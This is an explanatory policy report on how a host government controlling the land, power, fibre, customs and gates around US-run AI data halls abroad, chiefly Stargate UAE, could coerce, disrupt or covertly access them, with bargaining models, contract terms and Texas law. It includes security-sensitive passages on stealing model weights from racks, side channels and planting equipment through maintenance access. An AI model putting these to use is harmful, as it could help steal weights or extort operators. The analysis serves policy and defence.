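# Host control of land, power, network and perimeter around US-run data halls abroad

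## What the host controls and what the operator controls

American technology companies operate data centres in many countries, and some of the largest new ones are built to run artificial intelligence models. A company that runs such a site abroad holds the passwords to the machines, but the land, the power station and the road to the gate usually belong to the host country or to firms close to its government. The host country could in principle use them to pressure the company, shut down the site or secretly gain access to the machines.

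The host is the state where the site is located, together with the state-owned or state-linked firms that supply the site's land, power, fibre and guards. The operator is the US company that administers the servers and decides who may log in to them. The servers are in a data hall, which is a room or building on a larger campus. Responsibility for power, fibre or entry passes from host to operator at a handover point, such as a piece of switchgear or a door.

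### Who does what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is an AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), the launch statement on UAE President Mohamed bin Zayed's website, the Emirati technology group G42 builds the 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the computing systems and Cisco the networking. G42 works through a subsidiary, Khazna Data Centers, whose work includes the structure and the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems (G42, 2025). G42 also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This makes the landlord hard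 to distinguish from the state, though their interests could still differ. In a diplomatic dispute, G42 might care more than a ministry would about keeping its American partners.

The chips may be Emirati property too. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the "likely" owner. The reported export agreements leave open whether G42 or Oracle buys the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, but this restricts who may use the chips, not who may own them. A "US-run" data hall can therefore have a building and processors that both belong to the host. It is unconfirmed whether any of the campus was running by December 2026. Kamel's *Stargate UAE's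 first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gave that quarter as the target for the first 200 megawatts. In September 2026 Reuters reported that it was due by the end of the year, and on 17 November a marketing release on the trade site IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described it as "supposed to be live this year". A day later Epoch AI put current power at zero and projected 200 megawatts for December. However, its newest satellite image dated from November 2025, so the zero reflects a lack of recent evidence, not an observation that the site was idle.

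### From the border to the server

Every server enters the country through customs. Host officers and airport cargo handlers have custody of the crates until customs releases them to the owner's freight agent, and that release is the first handover point. The process repeats for each spare part and new generation of chips for as long as the site operates.

The host never hands control of the airspace to the operator. Its air force and aviation authority decide what flies over the site and what they will shoot down. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Emirati planners were adding drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment to the design of the AI campus, and were likely to spread the later phases over several locations. Dispersal helps against missiles but much less against the host, since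 the same state governs every location.

The state or a state-linked developer commonly owns the land, and the operator rents all or part of a building. The outer perimeter includes the campus fence, gates and roads, and the airspace above. Guards at the outer gate usually work for the landlord, often through a security firm that the host licenses. The host also runs the police and fire services, and the operator can hardly refuse them entry in an emergency. The inner perimeter is the controlled entry to the data hall, where the operator's staff or contractors normally check people in.

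How many people the outer gate keeps out depends on what else is behind it. The Abu Dhabi plan covers 10 square miles and includes a science park. In The National's *Stargate UAE progress*, Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, described a site with "community, industry, R&D and logistics" around the data centre. Many people would have a legitimate reason to pass the outer gate of such a campus, so keeping strangers away from the servers would depend mostly on the inner door. The launch statement does not specify who holds title to the land, guards the gates or carries the fibre.

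Control of electricity is better documented. EWEC, a state-linked utility, is the sole buyer and supplier of power and water in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. EWEC and TAQA, an Abu Dhabi energy group, announced financing for a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra for data-centre projects, but did not name Stargate UAE. TAQA will build, own and operate the plant and sell its output to EWEC for 24 years, and its transmission arm will build the grid connections. The energy newsletter MEES reported that the plant is due in 2027, so halls that opened in December 2026 would have to start on power from the rest of the grid.

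A data centre in the UAE that is dissatisfied with its electricity supplier has few alternatives. *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a legal guide published by Chambers (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), explains that the country has no open wholesale market and that data centres buy power through long-term contracts with single sellers such as EWEC. The guide also mentions a "self-supply" licence for generating power on one's own site in Abu Dhabi. A data centre with this licence would no longer depend on the grid feed, but it would still depend on fuel and on whoever grants the licence.

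Grid power typically arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and feed a busbar, a heavy metal conductor from which the site's circuits branch. At an ordinary leased site, the utility is responsible for the supply up to the busbar, the landlord from there to a point nearer the racks, and the operator from that point on. If Khazna keeps the electrical equipment it is installing at Stargate UAE, both the utility and the landlord there are on the host's side, and the operator's responsibility begins only at the point nearer the racks.

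A release on IT Business Net uses an estimate of about 140 kilowatts for a system of 72 Nvidia chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips make up roughly 1,400 systems and draw about 196 megawatts. The release assumes that the whole facility needs 1.18 times the power that reaches the computers, so a round 200 megawatts of computing requires 236 megawatts in total. The other 36 megawatts cover losses and run the cooling, without which the chips would overheat.

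If the grid feed fails, batteries typically power a site for minutes, and diesel generators power it for as long as the fuel lasts. The building owner normally owns the fuel tanks. Trucks refill them using the host's roads and the outer gate, so backup power still depends on the host.

How much water a data hall needs depends on how much its cooling system evaporates, which varies considerably between designs. Epoch AI lists the cooling at Stargate UAE as unknown. If the site does need a steady supply, it will have the same counterpart for water as for electricity. Hundt and colleagues describe it as a peculiarity of the UAE that utilities often procure, plan and dispatch power and water together. The handover point for water is usually a meter and valve where the main enters the site.

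Fibre leaves the campus in underground ducts, which telecommunications carriers generally own, and crosses the border at international gateways or cable landing stations that the host licenses. The carriers' cables connect to the tenant's equipment in a meet-me room, where responsibility passes from the carriers to the tenant. If the operator encrypts its traffic before that room, the carrier can't read it but can still observe how much data passes and when. A leak of this kind, through physical or traffic patterns rather than the data itself, is called a side channel.

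The landlord controls the building shell, and its technicians maintain the pumps, chillers and switchgear. Beyond the inner door, the operator's staff look after the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and decide who may open them. If the landlord also owns the chips, it may have some claim to inspect, repair or eventually remove them, and the contract has to settle what access that claim gives the landlord beyond the inner door.

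### What a login can and cannot do

The most valuable thing in the hall is the model weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A current 72-chip Nvidia rack has around 20 terabytes of fast memory, so it could hold a complete copy of a model that size, and a thief would need only one of the hall's roughly 1,400 racks.

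The operator can encrypt the weights in transit and on disk, but protecting them in use is harder. To produce an answer, the processor repeatedly multiplies the user's input by the weights, and it needs their true values to do so. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they add too much work to be practical for large models, so a chip in the hall has to decrypt the weights. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's own administrators, limits where the true values appear. The operator can also check a machine from abroad before sending it a key, using attestation, a signed report from a chip stating what hardware and software is running. The weights are still in the building, however, and laboratory tests are needed to establish how well these features withstand someone with physical possession of the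 hardware.

This already applies in the UAE, whatever the state of the Stargate halls. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists its GPT-5.6 models as available to business customers with all GPU work done inside the country. WAM, the state news agency, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI was processing an Abu Dhabi government project on GPUs in UAE data centres (*Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor WAM identifies the halls or their owners. But a GPU needs a model's weights to run it, so at least some GPT-5.6 weights must already be in the UAE.

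Administrator rights let the operator start and stop jobs, install software, close accounts and destroy keys from an office in the United States. They do not let it restore power that the utility has cut or get a fuel truck past a guard. Remote commands also have to reach the site over the host's fibre, so an operator that planned to wipe the machines in a crisis might be unable to get the command through.

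The operator can have each server fetch its keys from abroad when it starts and hold them only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A server that loses power then has only encrypted files on its disks, and it cannot restart the model until the operator sends a new key. A server that loses contact but not power keeps its keys unless the operator has set them to expire. Cutting the power hurts the operator but also destroys the readable copy of the weights, so a host that wanted to steal a model would have good reason to keep the power on. Controlling a substation does not let the host log in to the servers. To reach the data, it would need a way through the inner door, an insider, tampered equipment or a useful side channel.

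### Coercion, disruption and covert access

Coercion means threatening or imposing a loss at the site to win a concession. Disruption means stopping or degrading the site's work, whatever the motive, including by accident. Covert access means reaching hardware, cables or emissions without the operator's knowledge. An open breaker can be a simple fault, or it can be coercion if a demand comes with it. Coercion can also work without stopping anything, as when the host withholds a permit or a shipment that the operator is waiting for. Speed matters a lot in both cases, because a loss that takes months to take effect gives the operator time to move its work elsewhere.

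The table shows what a host could do with control of each layer, under the usual arrangements described above. It covers only physical ability, not law, cost or likelihood.

| Layer | Usual handover point | Coercion | Disruption | Covert access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | Release of cargo | Hold chips or spares | Slow | Yes, while crates are out of the operator's sight |
| Airspace | None | Withhold flights or defence | Only with an attack or a flight ban | Observation from above |
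| Land and lease | Lease boundary | Threaten eviction | Usually slow | Indirect, through choice of builders and neighbours |
| Roads and outer gate | Inner door | Block staff and deliveries | Grows over days | Brings people close to the hall |
| Grid feed | Substation busbar | Strong | Fast if backup fails | Side channel only |
| Backup fuel | Tank inlet | Strong during a grid cut | Once tanks run dry | Little |
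| Cooling water | Meter and valve | Depends on cooling design | Depends on storage | Little |
| Fibre | Meet-me room | Strong | Immediate for outside users if all routes close | Side channel, plus any unencrypted traffic |
| Building shell and plant | Inner door | Withhold maintenance | Fast if cooling or power plant stops | Yes, during construction and repairs |
| Hall, rack and server | Operator holds these | Seizure | By force | Yes, for anyone who gets in unnoticed |

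The layers that give the host the most leverage over the operator are mostly of little use for theft. A cargo shed gives the host little immediate leverage but may be a better place to tamper with a server.

The reporting on Stargate UAE contains no documented case of a government coercing a US-run AI cluster, which would be direct evidence that hosts use these abilities. The threats there came from Iran, whose armed forces released a video in April 2026 presenting the site as a potential target, and the host was trying to protect it. The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because the cluster may not have been running yet, a host and a company that settled a dispute in private would both have reasons to keep quiet, and successful covert access leaves no public record. The case therefore has to rest on several kinds of indirect evidence. Strategic analysis can explain when a host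 would gain from a threat, but cannot establish that anyone made one. Contracts and laws show who is formally allowed to do what. Outages at working data centres show how halls fail when power, cooling or fibre stops, usually without hostile intent. Older disputes over American military bases and diplomatic buildings do involve intent, but those sites held no AI chips. Laboratory attacks on hardware show what is possible for someone who already has physical possession of the machine, and measurements of power draw and network traffic test what an outsider can learn without touching it.

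## Strategic analysis: when control of a site becomes bargaining power

Research institutes in Washington have begun to ask what a host could gain from its control over an American AI site. They argue from incentives, sometimes supported by economic modelling, rather than from observed cases of hosts putting pressure on AI data halls.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, the host states could gain "structural leverage" over US technological and economic decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. The United States would find this leverage hard to remove because moving the sites would be so expensive. The paper compares the problem with the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, though it doesn't expect AI sites to become that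 concentrated.

Brookings treats physical vulnerability as a separate problem from dependency. Dependency acts through political pressure, whereas a drone strike does direct and perhaps permanent damage, and no agreement with the host can rule one out. A host that controls a substation has elements of both, since it would be using physical means for a political end. Unlike an attacker with drones, it can reverse its action by reconnecting the power once it gets what it wants, which makes an interruption much more useful for bargaining than destruction.

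Brookings aims to determine which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It does not conclude that American companies should build only in the United States, and it leaves the likelihood of each threat to later papers.

### Why companies build abroad

The main reason to accept the dependence is that electricity is hard to get quickly in the United States. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, and cites an estimate that training a leading model could take 5 gigawatts by 2030. The Gulf states have energy and capital, and their rulers can override the permitting process. Egan recommends supplying them with computing power under security conditions, but keeping the training of the most advanced models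 in the United States and its closest allies. If Washington followed this advice, a Gulf host could still threaten a company's revenue, but it would have less influence over the development of the next model.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models a 100-megawatt AI data centre over twelve years in ten countries. It finds that the most important variable is time to power, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. It estimates this at about 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States and 42 for Germany, before any delay from the war with Iran. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value. Doubling the price of electricity costs it less, about $441 million, because electricity comes to under 5% of revenue in the model. According to the paper, the trends are more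 reliable than any single figure.

The UAE can develop AI sites quickly partly because its officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritise them. In the United States, a comparable project has to satisfy several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. This slows the project, but it also makes it hard for any single office to stop it for political reasons. A government that can order utilities to prioritise a data centre can presumably also order them to delay it, so some of what attracts companies to the Gulf also gives the host government leverage.

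### From a sunk investment to a threat

Before construction starts, a company can make countries compete for the project, and the host has to offer good terms. Afterwards, much of the company's money is tied up in assets it can't move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can negotiate more easily with a company that "has sunk capital into your jurisdiction" than with one that serves it from another continent. The chips can in principle be moved by truck or aircraft, but they would have to leave by the host's roads and through its customs, and they would then need another hall with power. If a new site takes around two years to build, it can't protect the operator from a threat that takes effect in hours.

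Suppose that the host wants a concession that would cost the operator C dollars, and threatens to stop the site for T days if the operator refuses. The operator loses L dollars for each idle day. Alternatively, it can move the work elsewhere at a total cost of M. If p is the probability, in the operator's judgement, that the host would carry out the threat, then the expected cost of refusing is

p × min(L × T, M)

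where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. On money alone, the operator should give way if C is less than this. A good outside option makes M small, and so limits what the host can extract however long the stoppage.

The host also loses H dollars for each of the T days the site is idle, and its standing with investors and with Washington suffers some lasting damage, R. But it bears this total loss, H × T + R, only if the operator refuses its demand and the host carries out the threat. If the operator gives way, the threat has worked without being carried out, and the host loses almost nothing.

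The host may struggle to make its threat credible. Once the operator has refused, a blackout only harms the host, unless it expects the operator to give in partway through or wants to send a signal to other tenants. An operator that understands this will set p, the probability that the host follows through, low and refuse. The host can raise p by making the demand publicly, so that backing down would be embarrassing, or by briefly interrupting the supply to show that it is serious. Governments do sometimes cut off supplies despite the harm to themselves, as Cuba did with water to the American base at Guantanamo Bay and Turkey did with power to the one at Incirlik.

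The host may also want a concession that only Washington can grant, such as a chip licence or an arms sale. The operator has good lobbyists, but the host's leverage then depends on how much the operator's losses matter to the US government. The host could also combine pressure on the site with pressure elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, formally models how a dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships to extract concessions. A Gulf state is not dominant in that sense, but it could still combine threats. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* mentions freezing payments, returning to Chinese suppliers and trying to seize the chips.

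### A worked example

Reuters puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster at $30 billion. Suppose that the operator and its American partners own all of it, that its value falls to zero in equal steps over five years, and that the whole site stops. Each idle day then wastes

$30 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $16.4 million

of capital value. Five years is too short for the buildings and perhaps too long for the chips, which the Carnegie model replaces every four years. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, gives a range of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, and the top of that range would raise the loss to about $27 million a day.

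Carnegie's estimate for a year's delay gives a similar number. At $500 million to $550 million per 100 megawatts, a one-gigawatt site loses $14 million to $15 million for each day of delay. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. A company whose site opens late may not have bought the chips yet, and most of its revenue is postponed rather than lost. In an outage, the chips are already installed and losing value, and the company can't recover that day's sales.

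Lost sales are therefore a better measure of an outage's cost if the operator can't move the work elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, assuming $10 per chip-hour and 70% use. At that rate, a gigawatt site would take in about $65 million a day. Adding the $16 million to this would be double counting, because the sales pay for the capital.

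During a blackout, the host loses electricity sales and rent. *The Landlord Question*, Marks's article for the Arab Gulf States Institute, gives a Saudi tariff for cloud computing of $0.048 per kilowatt-hour, which can stand in for the price in Abu Dhabi. At that rate, a site drawing a steady gigawatt uses about $1.2 million of electricity a day, or 24 million kilowatt-hours. The net loss is probably smaller because the utility also saves fuel. Marks suggests that the Saudi state may be selling power to data centres for less than it costs to generate, in which case a blackout could save the host money on electricity.

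The rent has to be assumed. Bank of America research cited in the Carnegie paper puts IT equipment at about 80% of capital spending, which would leave $6 billion of the $30 billion for buildings, power equipment and cooling. A landlord recovering $6 billion over ten years would need about $1.6 million a day before any profit. The table uses this figure as the rent whenever the host owns the buildings, and a five-year period for the chips in every case.

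| Who owns the cluster | Operator's side loses per idle day | Host's side loses per idle day |
|---|---|---|
| Operator owns chips and buildings | $16.4 million of capital value | $1.2 million, plus any ground rent |
| Host owns buildings, operator owns chips | $13.2 million of capital value | $2.8 million |
| Host owns chips and buildings | No capital value, but the profit from using the chips | About $16 million |

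If the operator owns only the chips, a week-long stoppage by the host would cost the operator about $92 million in capital value and the host about $20 million. If the operator sees a one in ten chance that the host would carry out a threat to do this, its expected loss is about $9 million, and any concession that costs less is worth making. Measured by lost sales, less the rent and electricity the operator would save, the figure is about $44 million. Neither sum is large next to a $30 billion project. Such a threat might win the host a higher rent or a favour for a local partner, but is unlikely to change American foreign policy. For that, the host would need a much longer stoppage, a more credible threat or a site that the operator could not do without.

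Ownership of the chips changes the result more than any other assumption here. Soliman notes that Gulf states supply the capital for many of these projects, and the chips at Stargate UAE may well belong to G42. If so, the host's side would waste about $16 million a day to deprive the operator of its profit, which makes the threat of a long blackout much less credible. The loss could shift back to the operator if the contract obliged it to keep paying for chips it couldn't use. It also matters whether G42 and the government count their losses together, since a ministry might be willing to impose a loss it does not bear.

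A host that owns the chips could also evict the operator and run them itself, and ownership makes this more attractive and a blackout less so. If the host can find software, customers and staff, a takeover would end the idle time and most of the host's loss. The takeover's success would depend on whether Nvidia and the US government could make the chips useless or only hard to maintain.

### Why a slow permit may work better than a blackout

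A host can delay a permit for a data centre's next building without attracting the attention that a blackout would, since a blackout at a famous site makes the news and everyone knows who controls the grid. Egan describes how China has used this kind of deniability in trade. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo, China restricted Norwegian salmon, citing contamination, and Norway's share of China's salmon imports fell from about 90% to under 30% by 2013. China banned Australian rock lobster in 2020, officially over heavy metals, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. In both cases a buyer punished a seller, and Egan uses them to warn about Chinese technology, not Gulf landlords. But a host that issues permits and inspects generators could easily use the same method.

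In the model, deniability reduces R, the damage to the host's reputation. The host's daily loss is also small. Carnegie estimates that a three-month delay at an American 100-megawatt site costs about $178 million, which scales to roughly $356 million for a 200-megawatt phase. The host would postpone about $21 million of electricity sales at the Saudi tariff. The three-month figure is rough because the model discounts cash by whole years, but even a large error would not close the gap. The comparison assumes that the operator's side is paying for the new phase. If the host is paying, the delay mostly hurts the host.

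The operator would struggle to prove that a delay was deliberate, because construction times vary so much between projects that three extra months fall well within the normal range. Deliberate technical faults would also be hard to prove. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a qualitative model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory in which attacks on cooling and power controls leave less evidence of who acted than a physical strike does. The model concerns rival states more than hosts, but a host's own technicians would find it even easier to pass off interference as a fault.

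Deniability, however, makes delay harder to use as leverage, because an operator that takes the delay for ordinary bureaucracy won't know that it is supposed to concede anything. The host has to convey the demand somehow, perhaps in a private conversation, which the operator can then report to Washington. Delay also puts little pressure on a company that has no plans to expand. It works best while a campus is still growing, as the one in Abu Dhabi is.

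### What the host needs from the United States

A host's strongest reason to behave well is that it needs more chips. Egan argues that the United States "retains considerable leverage" because no alternative supply exists, and that China cannot meet its own demand, let alone the Gulf's. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), so nearly every other state depends on decisions made in those two countries. Washington also releases chips gradually. Broadband Breakfast reported in 2026 that only a fraction of those promised to G42 had received export approval. A host still waiting for most of its order risks losing those chips if it starts a dispute over a site's power supply.

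This reply works slowly, however. Chips already in the hall keep running if the next shipment doesn't arrive, and the host may not feel the loss for a year or more, whereas a power cut hurts the operator the same day. The reply also weakens as China improves. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* describes a route to the Gulf's AI ambitions through Beijing, though a longer and more complex one. Soliman reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May 2026 that his country was "not hedging", but an ambassador would say this whether or not it was true.

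Software gives the United States a faster way to apply pressure, because an operator can withdraw its models from the host's ministries and banks within hours. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) suggests that US jurisdiction over American operators abroad may be Washington's second most far-reaching lever over AI in other countries, after chip export controls. Oracle chairman Larry Ellison has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country, according to Reuters. If the host's government comes to rely on the site, cutting its power would disrupt government offices as well as the operator's revenue. The host could try to protect its own services by cutting power to only some of the halls, but the operator decides which machines run which work.

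The two sides also have financial ties outside the site. In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing taking part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Abu Dhabi can also apply pressure by delaying that investment, without interfering with the site, but once it held shares it would lose from anything that damaged OpenAI.

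Using control of a site as leverage could also damage the host's reputation with investors. In the Carnegie model, the UAE's advantage over the United States as a location is worth only about 3.5%. A six-month delay, together with more expensive construction and war insurance, turns that advantage into a 1.7% disadvantage. If investors came to expect political delays of that length, the country would lose its main selling point. A government that values the site as a reason for American protection would also weaken that reason by threatening the site. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and Brookings expects that concentrating AI sites abroad could lead the United States to take on new commitments to defend them.

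All of this assumes that the host looks several years ahead. In a contested succession, a faction might need money or foreign recognition within weeks and care little about what investors will think later. The people who controlled the gate or the substation might not be the ones who would face the consequences of using it as leverage.

War can also make a host more willing to use its control of a site. Joseph Farsakh, in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, writes that the same Amazon infrastructure that hosted Gulf banks was processing targeting data for American military operations, and that Gulf governments had no meaningful say before the strikes on Iran began. A host that feared retaliation might demand that an operator keep such work out of the country, and threaten to disconnect the site if it refused. Other investors might well sympathise, which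 would limit the damage to the host's reputation. Treaty promises might not hold in such circumstances. Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more autonomy without breaking with Washington, and thinks they are unlikely to redirect their technology investments.

### Whether the operator can leave

Data-centre tenants can move some kinds of work more easily than others. Marks describes inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests, as "migratory". An operator that keeps copies of its model elsewhere can redirect those requests, though users wait somewhat longer. Marks also argues that a tenant cannot switch suppliers the way an oil customer can, because its data, model weights and customers' work are all on the landlord's property, but this is too strong for work like inference. After the March strikes, Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out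 of the Middle East. The hardest work to move is probably whatever must stay in the country by law or contract, and much of that belongs to the host's own agencies and companies.

Moving work requires spare chips elsewhere. While computing power is scarce, the operator has to displace other customers to make room, and M in the model includes what it would have earned from them. Losing one site is expensive but manageable for a company with dozens of large ones, but a company that has put a third of its capacity in one country may have nowhere to move the work. M then exceeds any realistic L × T, and the outside option no longer protects the operator.

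Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this could eventually matter for the whole market. They compare large hosts with members of the oil producers' group OPEC, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply would be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus would be close to 5% of that if it were finished by then, and the 8 to 10 gigawatts that Soliman counts in plans across the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar would be up to a tenth.

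The comparison with oil overstates the host's bargaining power in one respect. As CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* points out, computing power has no single point of capture. It depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, which different countries control. An oil producer that stops exporting can sell its oil later, but a host that stops a data hall is left with ageing chips that it may be unable to replace without American permission. The host could still do the operator serious harm, but it would struggle to sustain an embargo for years.

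## What contracts, licences and laws say

A host can sometimes put pressure on an operator without breaking the law. The lease, the power contract and the host's own statutes all let someone enter, inspect or disconnect the site in certain circumstances, and a host can use those rights for purposes they were not written for.

The most important documents for the Gulf's AI sites are private. The companies behind Stargate UAE have not published its lease, its power supply agreement or the contract that divides the work between G42, OpenAI and Oracle. But landlords and utilities around the world tend to reuse the same clauses, so the usual terms are a reasonable guide to what the Gulf contracts may contain.

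### The lease and the power contract

A data-centre lease normally lets the landlord enter the rented space to inspect it and maintain the building's equipment. The landlord must give notice, often a day or so, except in an emergency. A tenant can negotiate the right to escort visitors and keep them away from the racks, but the strength of these protections depends largely on who decides that there is an emergency. If the landlord's cooling pipes or power panels are inside the hall, its technicians have a lawful reason to enter regularly. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how short-term local contractors often swap servers in shared data centres, and argues that a technician with regular access could get around keycard doors, cameras and logs to plant equipment. Shah and Feldman are mainly worried about Chinese tenants and cite no case of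 such tampering, but a landlord's technicians would have a similar opportunity.

A utility can normally disconnect a customer without notice if the connection endangers people, equipment or the rest of the grid, and after a warning if the customer doesn't pay. It may also have the right to curtail supply, making the customer use less for a time. Customers with firm contracts are the last to lose power. Interruptible contracts are cheaper, or available sooner, because the customer accepts cuts. An operator in a hurry to open might take interruptible power, and the utility could then cut the site's power for hours without breaching the contract.

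A force majeure clause excuses a party that can't perform because of an event outside its control, such as a war or an earthquake. Many of these clauses also cover government orders, which creates a problem when the government owns the supplier. If a ministry ordered EWEC, Abu Dhabi's power buyer, to disconnect a data hall, EWEC could argue that the order was beyond its control and that it owed nothing. A careful operator would insist that the clause exclude orders from the host's own government, or that the host's side pay for the losses they cause. Long-term power contracts sometimes include such a term, called "political force majeure".

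Step-in rights allow one party to take over work that another has failed to do. An operator with such a right could run the landlord's chillers and generators if the landlord's staff walked out, provided it had people on site who knew the equipment. It couldn't restore the grid feed, because the utility isn't a party to the lease. Lenders often have step-in rights too. If Gulf funds had financed the operator's chips, a default could let them bring in another company to run the hall, and an operator that withheld rent in protest at a blackout might cause that default.

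Even a clear breach may cost the landlord little. Data-centre leases commonly give the tenant a rent credit for an outage, let it end the lease after repeated failures, and exclude claims for lost profits. Based on the earlier estimates for a 1-gigawatt site, a full rent refund would cover only about one-fortieth of the operator's lost sales.

Large contracts in the Gulf often choose English law and send disputes to arbitration in London or in one of the Emirati financial centres, which keeps them out of the host's ordinary courts. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which commits their courts to enforcing foreign arbitration awards. Even an emergency arbitrator under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules normally has 15 days to issue a temporary order. A hall cut off from the grid with a few days of diesel would have shut down by then, and the order would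 bind only the companies that signed the contract. If a ministry had ordered the cut, the operator might have no contract with the state to sue under. An investment treaty can let a foreign company take a government itself to arbitration, but the United States has none with the UAE.

### The host's public powers

A host government also has powers that don't depend on any contract. Under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, while the United States can claim it over American companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* points out that neither claim amounts to control, which depends on who can enforce the claim and whether the company cooperates. The host can send police to the site, and the US government can put pressure on the operator's managers, who are mostly in the United States.

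Fire services almost everywhere can enter a burning building without the occupier's consent and cut its electricity, as firefighters have done at an Amazon data centre. In the UAE, civil defence authorities also enforce the national fire code and must approve new buildings. An inspector could therefore delay a hall's opening, or ask to see inside one already running. The request would be hard to dismiss as a pretext, because data centres contain large batteries and diesel tanks that a conscientious inspector would want to check.

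Telecommunications carriers need a licence from the state. The UAE requires one under a 2003 federal law, and state-linked shareholders control both main carriers there, e& and du. A regulator can order a licensed carrier to block a service or close a route. Laws in most countries, including the United States, also require carriers to help the authorities intercept traffic. Encryption limits what the host can learn from intercepted traffic, but the host could also order the operator's local subsidiary to hand over the keys. Local staff might face prosecution for refusing, even if only their US colleagues had the keys.

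Grid operators need the authority to disconnect customers because supply and demand have to match from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls. If it falls far enough, generators shut down automatically to avoid damage, and the whole network can collapse. An operator short of power therefore disconnects some customers to keep supplying the rest. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts is an obvious choice, particularly if it has its own generators.

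### How Texas limits the same power

In 2025, Texas wrote a power of this kind into law for large sites. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets rules for new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts, or above a lower threshold if the state's utility commission chooses one. It applies in the region managed by ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator. Customers must disclose any backup generation that could meet at least half of their site's demand. In an emergency, ERCOT may direct the local utility to make these customers switch to their own generators or reduce their load, but only after using all the market services available to it, apart from those that stabilise frequency.

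A separate section of the Act covers emergencies in which utilities, as a last resort, cut off ordinary customers to save the grid. Before connecting a customer at transmission voltage, the utility must develop a protocol for curtailing it in such an emergency and install any equipment this requires. The section applies to sites connected after 2025, except critical industrial loads and gas facilities. The Act refers only to curtailing these customers, never to disconnecting them. Its guarantee of 24 hours' notice applies only to a voluntary scheme that pays large customers to reduce demand.

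The utility commission went further in July 2026, when it approved a 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that the site could shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a physical breaker if necessary, Utility Dive reported. The site is not paid for doing so. According to White & Case, the site must disconnect fully when ERCOT instructs it to during a transmission emergency, with 60 minutes' notice only "when practicable". The developer, Crusoe, and the planned operator, Ensign, had argued that taking the entire site offline was disproportionate. Under other Texas rules, described in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, a data centre that drops off the grid during brief disturbances can be ordered to disconnect.

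An American company can't avoid emergency disconnection by building at home. In Texas, though, a data hall operator has some way to tell whether the emergency is real, because the law specifies what ERCOT must try first, the same terms apply to other large customers, and ERCOT publishes data on the state of the grid. In Abu Dhabi, state-linked companies both sell the power and run the grid, so an operator would have few independent sources to check. A contract could reduce this problem by tying curtailment to a measurement such as grid frequency, which anyone can monitor from a wall socket, and by requiring the utility to cut comparable customers at the same time. Frequency would be an imperfect test, because utilities sometimes have good reason to shed load before it falls.

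### American conditions on chips and model weights

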